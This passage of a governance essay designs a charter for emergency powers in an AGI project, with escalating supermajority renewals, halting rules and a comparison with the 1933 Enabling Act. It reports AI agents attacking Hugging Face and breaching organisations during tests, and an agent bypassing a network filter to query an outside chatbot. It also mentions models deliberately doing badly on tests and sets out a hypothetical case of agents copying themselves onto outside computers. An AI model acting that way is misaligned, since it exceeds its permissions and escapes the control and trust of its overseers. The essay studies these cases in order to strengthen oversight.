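| Ground for the exception | Imminent catastrophe caused by a reckless actor | Rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Rival has a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Who may use it | Anthropic, consulting governments | Anthropic | OpenAI's leaders |
| Time limit | None | None | None |
| Renewal vote | None | None | None |

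OpenAI's conditions are the best of these. Because it has to announce the change, employees and journalists can ask whether the rival's system is really so unsafe. But OpenAI has to meet the conditions only once, when it lowers the safeguards. If the rival improves its protections a month later, the clause doesn't require OpenAI to raise its own again. The requirement to stay safer than the rival also sets a minimum that depends on the rival, so the least careful developer in the world could push it very low.

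The companies have a serious argument for these exceptions. If a reckless rival will release a dangerous model anyway, a careful company that stops may lose its influence and its ability to do safety research without making anyone safer. This argument is more convincing for small changes than for large ones, and it depends on the company's own estimate of the rival's behaviour. If the exceptions had an expiry date, the company could still make the argument, but it would have to show again, perhaps every two months, that the rival was still behaving that way.

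Commercial pressure makes the argument tempting even when it is weak. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its AI. Anthropic also warned investors, according to NDTV Profit, that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Whether commercial pressure or that purpose prevails would depend on who decides, and outsiders have no vote.

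### The pauses of 2026

Both companies have also paused work after security incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepared its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its models breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

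A broader pause followed at OpenAI in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had bypassed a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

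In each case the company chose what to stop and when to start again. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack two days before OpenAI restarted its largest run, but the decision to restart was OpenAI's. The September condition was the company's own confidence, which gave outsiders nothing definite to check.

OpenAI's settlement with Delaware's attorney general lets the foundation's safety committee halt the release of a model. No comparable body has to approve an exception for a race before it takes effect, so making an exception is riskier but needs less agreement than halting a release.

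An expiry date on a company's pause would have the same drawback as one on a pause ordered by Congress, because training would resume even if no one had fixed the fault that caused the pause. If a board of nine needed eight votes to continue a pause, two directors could restart a system that had just broken into another company's computers.

Companies also have strong reasons to end a pause voluntarily. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. A company with bills that large loses money every week its chips stand idle, and its competitors gain ground. It has no similar incentive to restore a safety test it has suspended, so the exception needs a deadline more than the pause does.

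A pause still needs some limits. A chief executive could use one to shut down a team investigating him, or a government could use one to favour a rival company. A pause can also stop necessary safety work. Anthropic had good reason to halt the cybersecurity evaluations, since the breaches happened during such tests, but OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluations, which a company needs to learn whether a model is safe to run again. Safety testing and security repairs should continue during a pause wherever engineers can do them without repeating the accident.

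Outsiders may soon see more of this evidence. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed slowing AI development, in part by placing independent evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic committed to that step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will accept evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. The evaluators could tell a board whether the reason for a pause or an exception still held. They would have much more influence if the company had to publish their findings before it restarted training or kept a safeguard switched off.

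## A renewal rule for an AGI project, written out

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's exception for a race ends on a set date or needs a second vote. Plans for a future AGI project mostly share this gap. They have good rules for stopping dangerous work and for keeping one country from taking over, but three detailed plans from 2025 and 2026 set no date for a leader's emergency powers to end.

### What the published designs offer

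In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines that the American government has taken direct control of AGI development. Her main worry is a catastrophic accident, so her emergency procedure is designed to stop training. Any technical employee who suspected extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through one designated contact. The project would keep the contact away from the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Whoever halted the run would have to justify it to the compliance and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. A credible threat would go to the board within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to extend the halt or resume training. The president could also order a halt alone.

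Her board would need only a simple majority for minor, reversible decisions, but a supermajority to resume training after a pause or to start using a new model inside the project. She does not cover leaders who want to do more than the rules allow, and she leaves the concentration of power outside her scope. But she wants the project to prepare for an "internal coup", and suggests that stopping one may take emergency shutdowns or military intervention. She does not say who would hold these sweeping emergency powers or for how long.

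Forethought designed its international project partly to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once they had produced AGI. All nine founding governments would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each would also hold a piece of the encrypted model weights, which the project could decrypt only if two thirds of the founders agreed. Any four of the nine could therefore keep the weights locked. But the draft treaty has no emergency clause, and its list of major decisions does not include emergency powers, so the United States might be able to renew them alone.

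Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AGI development to companies whose shares investors anywhere could buy, under rules set by the host government. He expects AI progress to outrun ordinary regulation, so much would depend on the discretion of a few executives, as a military campaign depends on its field commanders. He suggests close contact between the company and the government, such as regular meetings with a task force or officials working inside the company. He proposes no expiry date for this discretion.

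An appendix to Bostrom's paper describes something close to a renewal vote. Each country in a group would use a cryptographic key to send regular messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. Bostrom wants to protect foreign investors from an American seizure, and in his example any two thirds of the countries could halt the machines. With nine countries, six would have to stop sending, so four could keep the data centres running. Four of nine is a low bar for continuing, but a country that sends nothing counts against continuing, as it should under a sunset clause. Engineers could build an escalating supermajority into the hardware by raising the number of messages needed over time.

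Lucas Assis, an independent researcher in Brazil, made the one proposal with a firm end date. His "Cincinnatus Token" is a cryptographic key that would give one person emergency authority for exactly 72 hours. Two oversight bodies would each have to approve it by a two-thirds vote, and a random draw from a sealed list of 7 to 20 candidates would choose the holder. The holder could not extend the term, rewrite the charter, alter records or give orders that outlast the 72 hours. They would face an inquiry within a day of leaving.

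The fixed end and the bans are worth copying. Making everyone who voted yes forfeit their positions pending the outcome is probably a mistake. It is meant to discourage careless votes, but it would also remove at least two thirds of the people who should be watching the holder. Assis has not set the thresholds that would trigger the procedure, and his post leaves open whether the two bodies could issue a second token when the first expired. He also reads Machiavelli as saying that good institutions make a holder's virtue unnecessary, although Machiavelli counted an uncorrupted people among the conditions that kept Rome's dictators safe.

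### Declaring an emergency

The clause below is an illustration that no project has adopted. Its numbers are a starting point for debate, and its voting thresholds come from Ackerman.

> Article 1. An emergency can begin only if the incident panel certifies that a listed event has happened and that the ordinary rules are too slow to deal with it. The listed events are the theft of model weights, an AI system running outside the project's control, and an attack on the project's computers or staff. A rival's progress is not a listed event.

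> Article 2. Three council members serve as duty officers each month. Two of them may declare an emergency, and the project's director then holds the authority. Nobody may both declare an emergency and hold the authority. A declaration lapses after 72 hours unless the council approves it.

The panel would be a handful of outside engineers whom the council appoints in ordinary times. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly recommends that the people who track a foreign rival's progress have no part in building AGI, because builders may exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. She notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven much of their haste.

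The panel would also need permanent access. In 2026 a METR team studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the work, which included reading internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, took 11 weeks. An emergency approval under Ackerman's timetable could last two months, so a panel that started from scratch would report after the renewal vote.

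Declaring an emergency need not take long. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, the system American agencies use for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Three duty officers with a secure line could probably declare an emergency as quickly. Ackerman lets the executive act alone for a week or two because a legislature may have to reassemble, but 15 people can meet by video within three days.

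Article 1 would exclude some real dangers. If an engineer saw signs that a model was about to escape, for example, the panel could not yet certify an escape. But the project wouldn't need emergency authority to stop that model, because Article 12 has a separate, easier rule for halting.

### What the holder may and may not do

> Article 3. The holder may move staff and computing power to deal with the event, restrict access to buildings and model weights, install a security repair after 48 hours of outside testing instead of six weeks, and share information with governments without the usual approvals. The council may add a power for one term by 12 votes.

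> Article 4. No vote may allow the holder to change the charter, the council or the panel, alter records, change whom the project's AI systems obey, release model weights, train a larger model than the ordinary rules allow, or use AI against outsiders.

> Article 5. Articles 3 and 4 apply to what the project does, whatever policy or exemption it cites.

Bostrom's comparison with a field commander is a fair objection to a closed list, since nobody can write down in advance every decision that a fast crisis will need. The council's power to add to the list partly answers this objection. Adding a power takes 12 of 15 votes, which is a high bar, but most members should agree when the danger is obvious, and the added power would end with the term.

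Most of the acts that Article 4 forbids are hard or impossible to undo. Hastings-Woodhouse would allow irreversible decisions by supermajority, which is reasonable when a board has weeks to examine the evidence. But in the first days of an emergency, members may have only the holder's account, and a large majority may be no better informed than a small one. Assis instead proposes that reversing a decision must cost no more than making it. This test would rule out releasing model weights, because nobody can recall the copies. But it could permit a dangerous training run, since deleting a model costs far less than training it, and the test doesn't cover what the model did in the meantime. A list of forbidden acts like Article 4's is cruder than this test but harder to argue around.

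The ban on changing whom the AI systems obey matters more as those systems take over the staff's work. Forethought's draft treaty would also forbid building an AI loyal to any one person or country. An emergency gives a director a plausible excuse to ask for such an AI, because a system that takes orders from one person responds faster than one that checks with several.

### Evidence for members who might vote no

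> Article 6. The council sees everything the panel sees. Any four members may demand a document or question an employee. If the panel reports that the holder withheld evidence, the next renewal needs 12 votes. The council publishes the vote count the same day and the names when the emergency ends.

The rule lets any four members get the documents because four can stop a renewal at the highest threshold, so any group that could end the emergency could also see the evidence for deciding whether it should. The rule penalizes hiding evidence because Ackerman's rising threshold gives the holder a reason to hide it. Without a penalty, a holder who feared falling short of 9 votes would have little to lose by withholding a bad report.

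METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which evidence it had to leave out. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from a council sworn to secrecy. With each vote, the council could publish a list of what it withheld, as METR did.

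Some employees will know things that the director doesn't want the council to hear. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel in which a surrogate speaks for the employee, because fear of retaliation has often kept government staff from using such channels. Article 6 delays publishing the names of voters for a similar reason. Salvadoran deputies vote by public roll call, and few of them can safely oppose a popular emergency. The drawback of the delay is that the people who appointed a council member couldn't tell for some months how that member had voted.

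### The votes of a 15-member council

> Article 7. The council has 15 seats. The first approval needs 8 votes, the second 9, the third 11, and every later one 12. Absences, abstentions and empty seats count as votes against.

Seventy per cent of 15 is 10.5, which rounds up to 11. The table assumes that each approval lasts two months.

| Vote | When it falls | Share needed | Votes needed | Blocking minority |
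|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Within 72 hours of the declaration | More than half | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 2 months after the first vote | 60% | 9 | 7 |
| Third | 4 months after | 70% | 11 | 5 |
| Fourth and later | 6 months after, then every 2 months | 80% | 12 | 4 |

Each step raises the number of votes required by at least one, but on Anthropic's seven-seat board the same percentages would not do so at every step. At the last step four members can end an emergency, compared with two on a board of nine, so a single eccentric or corrupt member has less weight.

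> Article 8. Five appointers fill three seats each. They are the legislature's governing party, its opposition, the country's highest court, its national academy of sciences, and a group of allied governments. Each names alternates before any emergency. Only a court may remove a member during an emergency, and only for a crime or incapacity. If seats change hands on schedule, the current approval ends 14 days later. Changing any article needs 12 votes and cannot happen during an emergency.

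With three seats each, no appointer can win or block a renewal alone. Members from three appointers could win the first two votes with nine in favor, but the third vote needs support from a fourth appointer's members. Blocking at the last step takes members from at least two appointers. If the council used Forethought's voting shares, the United States would have about eight of the 15 seats, enough to win the first vote alone and block every later one.

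The appointers would not always be independent of one another. A governing party that had filled the highest court with loyalists might control six seats, which would be too few to win even the first vote but enough to block renewal from the third vote on. If it also controlled the science academy and had obedient allies, it would have 12 votes and could renew indefinitely. The arrangement makes capture slower and more visible, since someone would have to take over four institutions, but a government could still do it in a few years.

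The project has no seats, because people whose pay depends on the holder shouldn't vote on the holder's powers. Its director and staff would attend and answer questions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that her board follow the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The party limit is sensible, but three of five is 60 per cent, so one party could win the first two votes on its own. Appointment by the president would be a worse problem if the president were also the holder.

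She also wants members who understand catastrophic AI risk, and warns that machine learning experts may not. In a survey she cites, most of 111 AI experts had not heard of basic AI safety concepts, and those who had were much more worried. The choice of experts can therefore decide the votes, and an academy could defend picking either three worried specialists or three sceptical professors on merit.

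The fixed numbers in Article 7 stop a holder from winning a renewal by shrinking the council. A holder with 11 loyal members would gain nothing by removing opponents and would have to replace one with a supporter. To prevent this, the alternates must be in place beforehand, and only a court can call on them.

Counting empty seats as votes against also has a drawback. If one appointer stopped filling its three seats, all 12 remaining members would have to agree at the last step, so any one of them could end the emergency. Alternates reduce that risk but cannot remove it, because an appointer who dislikes the project can tell its alternates to stay away. Even so, letting a shrinking council renew the emergency would be worse.

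### Expiry, and starting again

> Article 9. When the authority ends, every order and permission that depends on it ends too. Engineers have 72 hours to stop any other work that the ordinary rules forbid. A security repair that skipped part of its testing may stay in place for six weeks while outside testers finish.

> Article 10. After an emergency ends, a new one needs as many votes as the next renewal would have needed. That number falls by one step for every six months without an emergency. In the first six months, a declaration takes effect only when the council approves it.

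The six weeks for repairs make it easier to vote against renewal, because letting the order expire would not reopen a security hole. Some states have made expiry harder to accept. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), a paper on emergency controls in blockchains, gives the example of Israel, whose government has repeatedly renewed a general state of emergency since 1948. Various laws may depend on the declaration to be valid, which gives the government a reason to renew it. An AGI project should not let anything it needs every day, such as a backup data centre or a contract with its security guards, depend on an emergency order.

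Article 10 uses Ackerman's falling threshold but makes it fall more slowly. After the first emergency lapsed, a bloc of 11 members could hold emergency authority for only two months in every eight, compared with about half the time under Ackerman's two-month steps.

The slower fall in the vote threshold makes it harder to respond to an unrelated crisis during the wait. The council would probably find 12 votes after a certified theft, but perhaps not after an event whose facts were less clear. But the project could still halt work, and most of the holder's remaining powers could go into the ordinary rules if they proved useful.

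### How long two months is

Two months between votes, though short for a legislature, may be long for an AGI project, because the holder's AI systems may improve a great deal in that time even if the ordinary rules govern every training run.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 196 days since 2019. If the doubling time is *d* and a term lasts *t*, task length grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* during the term. If *d* is four months and *t* is two months, that factor is 2 to the power one half, or about 1.4. If progress were ten times faster, the doubling time would be 12 days, and task length would double five times in one term, growing by a factor of 32.

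| Speed of progress | Doubling time | Growth in a 2-month term | Growth in 6 months | Term that allows 1.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 2 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 2 times | 8 times | 1 month |
| Ten times as fast | 12 days | 32 times | About 33,000 times | 6 days |

The last figure in the six-month column is absurd as a forecast, since no trend would run that smoothly for so long. But it shows that a threshold that takes six months to rise to 12 votes could get there far too late.

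The middle row may already describe one company. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The index is not the same as task length, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that about five points on a similar public index correspond to one doubling of task length at an 80 per cent success rate. If the index grew twice as fast, task length would therefore double in roughly half the time. Lorica reports that the estimate ran from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Nobody has measured anything close to a tenfold speed-up, though METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further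 acceleration over the next year.

### Calendar, compute or capability

The great advantage of a calendar term is that no one can dispute whether 60 days have passed. The holder can still exploit it by packing the most controversial work into the first weeks, or by asking for a vote when opponents are travelling.

A term could instead end when the project has used a certain amount of computing power, so that faster work would bring the vote forward. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so measuring raw compute would have missed it. Effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, is a better measure. Hastings-Woodhouse uses it as one trigger for safety reports. She notes that under their published policies OpenAI would test its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold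 increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold one.

The holder could game a term tied to compute by splitting one large run into several small ones, renting computers under another company's name, or running many copies of an existing model instead of training a new one. Effective compute also depends on an estimate of how much algorithms have improved, which the project's own researchers would make. A term tied only to compute might also never end, because a holder who trained nothing could keep using emergency powers to control buildings and staff for years.

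A term that ended when a model reached a listed capability would follow the danger most closely, but capability is hard to measure:

- The result depends on the measure. Naam reports that on real work at an 80 per cent success rate, models manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, by his adjusted figure, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, a gap of about five doublings.
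- The best-known measure is noisy. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that its confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. That range covers almost four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent pace.
- Results can come late. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that limited capacity may delay measurements for some time after a release or leave a model out entirely. It also covers public models, while much of the acceleration at Anthropic involved models that the company had not released.
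- Models may cheat. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

Anthropic has already faced a dispute over whether it had crossed such a line. In a public report in August 2026, it described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, after METR's report, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood. Anthropic may have described its estimate honestly, but if a renewal vote had depended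 on reaching a factor of two, the holder would have had a strong incentive to report a figure just below it.

> Article 11. An approval lasts 60 days. The council must also vote again before the project's effective compute doubles from its level at the last vote, and before staff use a model that the panel finds to have a listed dangerous capability. During an emergency, the project may not reach that level of compute or use such a model until the council has voted.

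Under this article, measured progress can shorten a term but never lengthen it. A holder who hides progress can delay the next vote only until the 60-day term ends. A holder who doesn't want an early vote can avoid it by slowing down, which is a reasonable condition for holding emergency powers. Each early vote also raises the threshold by one step. If progress were ten times faster and a vote fell at each doubling of task length, the council would reach the 12-vote threshold after 36 days, when task length had grown eightfold, instead of after six months.

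A fixed vote every six days would be simpler, but El Salvador's monthly votes became routine, and members who met that often would soon have little new evidence to discuss. If research moved fast enough, even Article 11 would fail, because a council can't absorb a panel's findings in a few hours. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a hard limit on how much a project's AI systems may speed up its research, since a 30-fold speed-up could require 30 times as much human review. The ban on passing a mark before the vote has a similar effect, because the project has to wait for the council however fast its systems could go.

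The weak point is the panel's measurement of effective compute. If the project's AI systems found a much better training method and the panel did not notice for a month, the vote would come a month late. A panel with full access to the code would usually notice sooner, but probably not always.

### A different rule for stopping

> Article 12. Any technical employee may halt one of the project's training runs for an hour. A duty officer may extend the halt to 72 hours. After that the run stays halted until 9 council members vote to resume it. Safety tests, security repairs and the panel's work continue.

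If extending a pause required an escalating supermajority, a few members could restart a faulty system by withholding their votes, as with a company's own pause. Article 12 therefore requires 9 votes to resume, and that number stays fixed. The table compares the two rules.

| | Emergency authority | Halting a run |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Two duty officers, after the panel certifies an event | Any technical employee |
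| If the council never meets | Authority ends after 72 hours | Run stays halted |
| Votes to continue it | 8, rising to 12 | None |
| Votes to end it | 8 refusals, falling to 4 | 9 in favour of resuming |

Hastings-Woodhouse gives precedents for letting junior staff stop work. On a Toyota production line, any worker who suspects a quality or safety problem can pull a cord that stops the line. After accidents in the 1970s, airlines began training junior crew members to challenge their captains. She admits that an employee could use the same power to sabotage the project, so she would require a senior person's approval for any halt longer than an hour. A project more worried about sabotage might let employees only request a halt, but then a fast-moving accident could get out of control before anyone replied.

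The number of votes needed to resume is open to argument. If it were 12, four members could freeze the project permanently. Many people would welcome that, and a charter could choose it openly, but an accident procedure would be an odd way to arrive at it. If it were 8, a bare majority under commercial pressure could restart a system that had just attacked someone. With nine, seven members from at least three appointers can keep a run halted.

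Hastings-Woodhouse would also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, before training resumed. She concedes that nobody can yet write a complete one for a model much more advanced than today's, and accepts that this would make pauses likely. Article 12 instead leaves the judgement to the council. That is weaker protection, but it lets members decide that a fault has been repaired well enough without claiming to have proved the system safe.

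Article 12 covers only the project's own training runs, to keep a director from using the halting power as a weapon. An order to shut down a competitor's laboratory is an attack on outsiders, which Article 4 forbids, and an order to stop the panel's inspections is not a halt under Article 12. Bostrom's key system could support the rule in hardware, because data centres that need regular messages from several institutions would stop automatically if those institutions withdrew consent.

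## The rule tested: a close rival, an escaped system, a project far ahead

A council of 15 members can end an emergency too early or allow a dangerous system to be turned back on. The director can also carry on after the council votes no. Three invented cases, with invented vote counts, show how each could happen under the clause.

### A rival three months behind

A project's leaders receive a report that a foreign laboratory is only three months behind. They want to skip the six weeks of outside testing that the ordinary rules require before staff may use a new model for AI research. The clause does not allow this, because Article 1 does not list a rival's progress as an emergency. If the report is right, the rival tests nothing, and the project's research stops during its own tests, each new model would shorten the lead by six weeks, and two would remove nearly all of it. The loss would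 probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model.

Suppose the rival got this close by stealing the project's model weights. Theft is a listed event, so two duty officers declare an emergency. Skipping tests is not one of the holder's standard powers, but the council can add it for one term with 12 votes.

| Vote | Day | Votes to continue the emergency | Votes to skip the tests | Result |
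|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 14 (8 needed) | 12 (12 needed) | Emergency continues without tests |
| Second | 63 | 12 (9 needed) | 10 (12 needed) | Emergency continues, tests return |
| Third | 123 | 10 (11 needed) | 9 (12 needed) | Emergency ends |

With simple majorities, the emergency and the untested models would both have continued past day 123. The ten members who lost that vote may have been right, since the rival still has the stolen weights and the danger hasn't passed.

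The council could end a power that is needed, causing harm *E*, or keep one that isn't, causing harm *K*. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and requires the power. Keeping the power makes sense when *pE* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, or when *p* is greater than *K*/(*E* + *K*). If the two harms are equal, the council should renew the power when it thinks the power is more likely needed than not. If keeping an unneeded power is four times as harmful as ending a needed one, members should be more than 80 per cent sure that it is needed before they renew it.

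*K* probably grows with time, because the project gets harder to control, so members should want to be surer at each renewal even if the rival stays just as close. The rising threshold captures this only roughly, because the share of votes doesn't measure how certain members are. Twelve members who each think the danger 55 per cent likely would renew, but four who think it 45 per cent likely could block eleven who are certain.

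The leaders' best answer is that *E* is enormous too, because a hostile state could win the race. But this argument would support almost any power on almost any evidence, and the rival's leaders could also use it. Letting leaders skip tests indefinitely seems a worse mistake than ending that power too early. Testing takes a few weeks per model, while an untested model that helps to build its successors could do irreversible damage. That judgement would be wrong if the rival were weeks from a decisive lead, but the council would need much better evidence than a leader's estimate to know that.

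### Escaped agents and a shutdown that expires

In the second case, AI agents that the project runs for its customers copy themselves onto computers at a university and two cloud companies. The panel certifies that a system is running outside the project's control. The director switches off the remaining copies of the model, because they might help the ones that escaped.

The council approves the emergency by 15 votes on day 3, by 14 on day 63 and by 12 on day 123. By day 183 the customers are angry and the project is losing money, though investigators still don't know how the agents escaped. Eleven of the 15 members vote to continue, one short of the 12 needed. Article 9 then ends every order that depends on the emergency authority, including the shutdown, so staff can turn the model back on.

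The separate rule for stopping was meant to prevent this, but it doesn't, because Article 12 covers only training runs and these agents are copies of a finished model. The rule needs a wider scope.

> The first sentence of Article 12 is amended to read: "Any technical employee may halt a training run, or any running copy of the project's models, for an hour."

The rest of the article would stay the same and cover both kinds of halt, so the four members who want to turn the model back on would be five votes short of the nine they need. Letting the halt expire would by itself bring the danger back, as it would with a company's pause on training. Anyone who writes an expiry date into a charter should therefore check what would be running once that date passes.

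If hospitals had come to rely on the agents, keeping every agent off for months might do more harm than the escape. The council could restore one service at a time, with 9 votes needed for each, so that members who trust the hospital version could approve it without approving the rest.

The copies on other people's computers are a harder problem. The project's own systems might find and delete them fastest, but they would have to break into the university's network, and Article 4 forbids using AI against outsiders. The ban could delay the response by days while lawyers and officials get the owners' consent. The ban still seems worth keeping, because without it a director could present an attack on a rival as a hunt for escaped agents. The project can reduce the delay by arranging consent in advance with large cloud companies.

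The clause could also delay warnings to governments if the surviving copies stay quiet until day 190 and then spread. Under Article 10, a new emergency needs 12 votes and can't begin before the council approves it. Staff could still halt the project's own models at once, but until the council approved the emergency, the director would need the usual approvals to warn governments. The duty to warn outsiders about an escaped system should be in the ordinary rules, which don't expire.

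### A director who ignores the vote

In the third case, foreign hackers attack the project's computers, and the director wins the first vote with 13 votes. Research then moves so fast that Article 11 brings the next votes forward. On day 30 he gets 10 votes, one more than he needs. On day 50 he gets 9 when he needs 11, so he loses the emergency authority and has 72 hours to stop any work that depends on it. Instead he tells the staff that foreign agents have infiltrated the council and that he will hand back power when the danger is over. By now his AI systems do most of the research and run the project's security, and perhaps no one outside the project can stop them.

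Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 is a well-documented test of how much an expiry date is worth against such a leader.

### The Enabling Act

Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Four weeks later, after a fire in the parliament building, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties. Morsey's collection of documents on the Enabling Act, *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933* (2010), calls this decree the real basic law of the Third Reich. Because the decree had no expiry date, the Enabling Act's expiry date never covered all of Hitler's emergency power.

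Hitler also wanted his cabinet to be able to make laws without parliament, the Reichstag, even laws that departed from the constitution. This required two thirds of the deputies to attend and two thirds of those present to vote yes. The Nazis and their nationalist allies held 340 of the 647 seats. The government barred all 81 Communists, and Hermann Göring, who presided, left them out of the total. By his count, 378 deputies made a quorum and 252 votes, 39 per cent of the elected chamber, could change the constitution. The governing parties also changed the rules so that absent deputies could count as present, which would have defeated a boycott. They didn't need the change, because 94 of the 120 Social Democrats came. The other 26 were under arrest or had fled.

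Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from the Catholic Centre party, recalled an SS man standing behind every row of seats. Hitler mixed threats with promises. He told the Centre that a committee would hear about planned laws, but the morning after the vote he told his cabinet that the committee would meet only when the government found it useful. According to one Centre deputy, 14 of the party's deputies opposed the bill in a trial vote. In the chamber, all 72 who attended voted yes, and the Act passed on 23 March by 444 votes to 94.

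The opposition might have stopped the bill, but only by acting together. If only the Centre had switched to no, the bill would still have passed with 69 per cent of the votes. If the Centre's Bavarian sister party had switched too, the bill would have failed by six votes. It would have failed by four if the Centre had voted no and all 120 Social Democrats had been free to attend.

The Act was to expire on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another government replaced Hitler's. *Ermächtigungsgesetze von 1914 bis 1933 und die SPD* (2014), a paper by the German parliament's research service, lists eleven earlier enabling acts since 1914 and says the expiry date served to make the Act falsely resemble them. The Bavarian party's speaker told the chamber that the Act's length and content had no precedent in German history, but announced that his party would vote for it. Brüning claimed in 1946 that he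 had agreed with the nationalists' leader on a six-month version that would have restored civil liberties, but that a revolt among the nationalists wrecked the plan. He was then defending his own vote for the Act, so his account needs some caution.

Ackerman's rising threshold would probably not have saved the Reichstag. The 444 votes for the Enabling Act were 68.6 per cent of all elected deputies, enough for a renewal at 60 per cent in late May but nine votes short of 70 per cent in late July. By then, however, no opposition was left to vote against renewal, because on 14 July the cabinet had used its new powers to make the Nazis the only legal party. The Act protected the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber of the German states, as institutions, but not the people who sat in them. Even that protection failed after the all-Nazi Reichstag passed another law in January 1934, this one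 with no expiry date, that let the cabinet write new constitutional law. Two weeks later the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat.

| Date | Decision | Vote | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 1933 | Act passed | Reichstag, 444 to 94 | 1 April 1937 |
| 30 January 1937 | First extension | Reichstag, unanimous | 1 April 1941 |
| 30 January 1939 | Second extension | Reichstag of 855 deputies, no opposition parties | 10 May 1943 |
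| 10 May 1943 | Extension by Hitler's decree | None | None |

The officials who prepared these extensions did not think the Reichstag could refuse. In 1937 a justice ministry official, Kritzinger, argued that the government now made laws in its own right, and that asking the Reichstag for permission would wrongly place the Reichstag above Hitler. The interior minister drafted a law to make Hitler the permanent lawgiver, but Hitler preferred to extend the old Act, for psychological reasons and because of opinion abroad. In 1939 the extension took a single day. An official reminded Hitler of the expiry date, which was more than two years away. Hitler asked for a later date, and the Reichstag passed it.

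Hitler planned to have the Reichstag extend the Act again in January 1943, then cancelled the session. In March an official listed the remaining options. One was to let the Act lapse and carry on, because the public took Hitler's signature as the natural way to make law and only a few lawyers remembered where the power came from. Hitler instead extended the Act's powers by decree and reserved the right to ask the Reichstag to confirm it later. The Allies repealed the Act in September 1945. By then the cabinet had made 986 laws under it, while the Reichstag had made seven.

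### Taking what cannot be given back

Ackerman expects a holder of emergency power who will need more votes later to behave better now, but one who expects to lose the vote could rush to do things that a later vote can't undo. Which effect is stronger depends on whether good behaviour could win the missing votes.

Suppose a director has nine firm supporters and six undecided members. If restraint raises his chance of getting 11 votes on day 123 from 10 per cent to 60, he has a good reason to be careful. If the six will oppose him whatever he does, restraint cannot win him the vote, and he will lawfully have only the first four months. A threshold that rises beyond the holder's reach could therefore make him more dangerous than one that stops just within it. Ackerman's case is stronger when the council is undecided than when it has already split into camps.

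Hitler took drastic action early even though the Enabling Act gave him a flat four-year term with no rising threshold. He used the first months to remove everyone who could later have voted against him. His cabinet made 218 laws in the nine months after the Act passed, more than in any later full year. Some of those laws probably cleared the ordinary backlog of a new government. But a holder who wants permanent power has reason to move early under any deadline, and a threshold that rises over six months gives him more reason to hurry.

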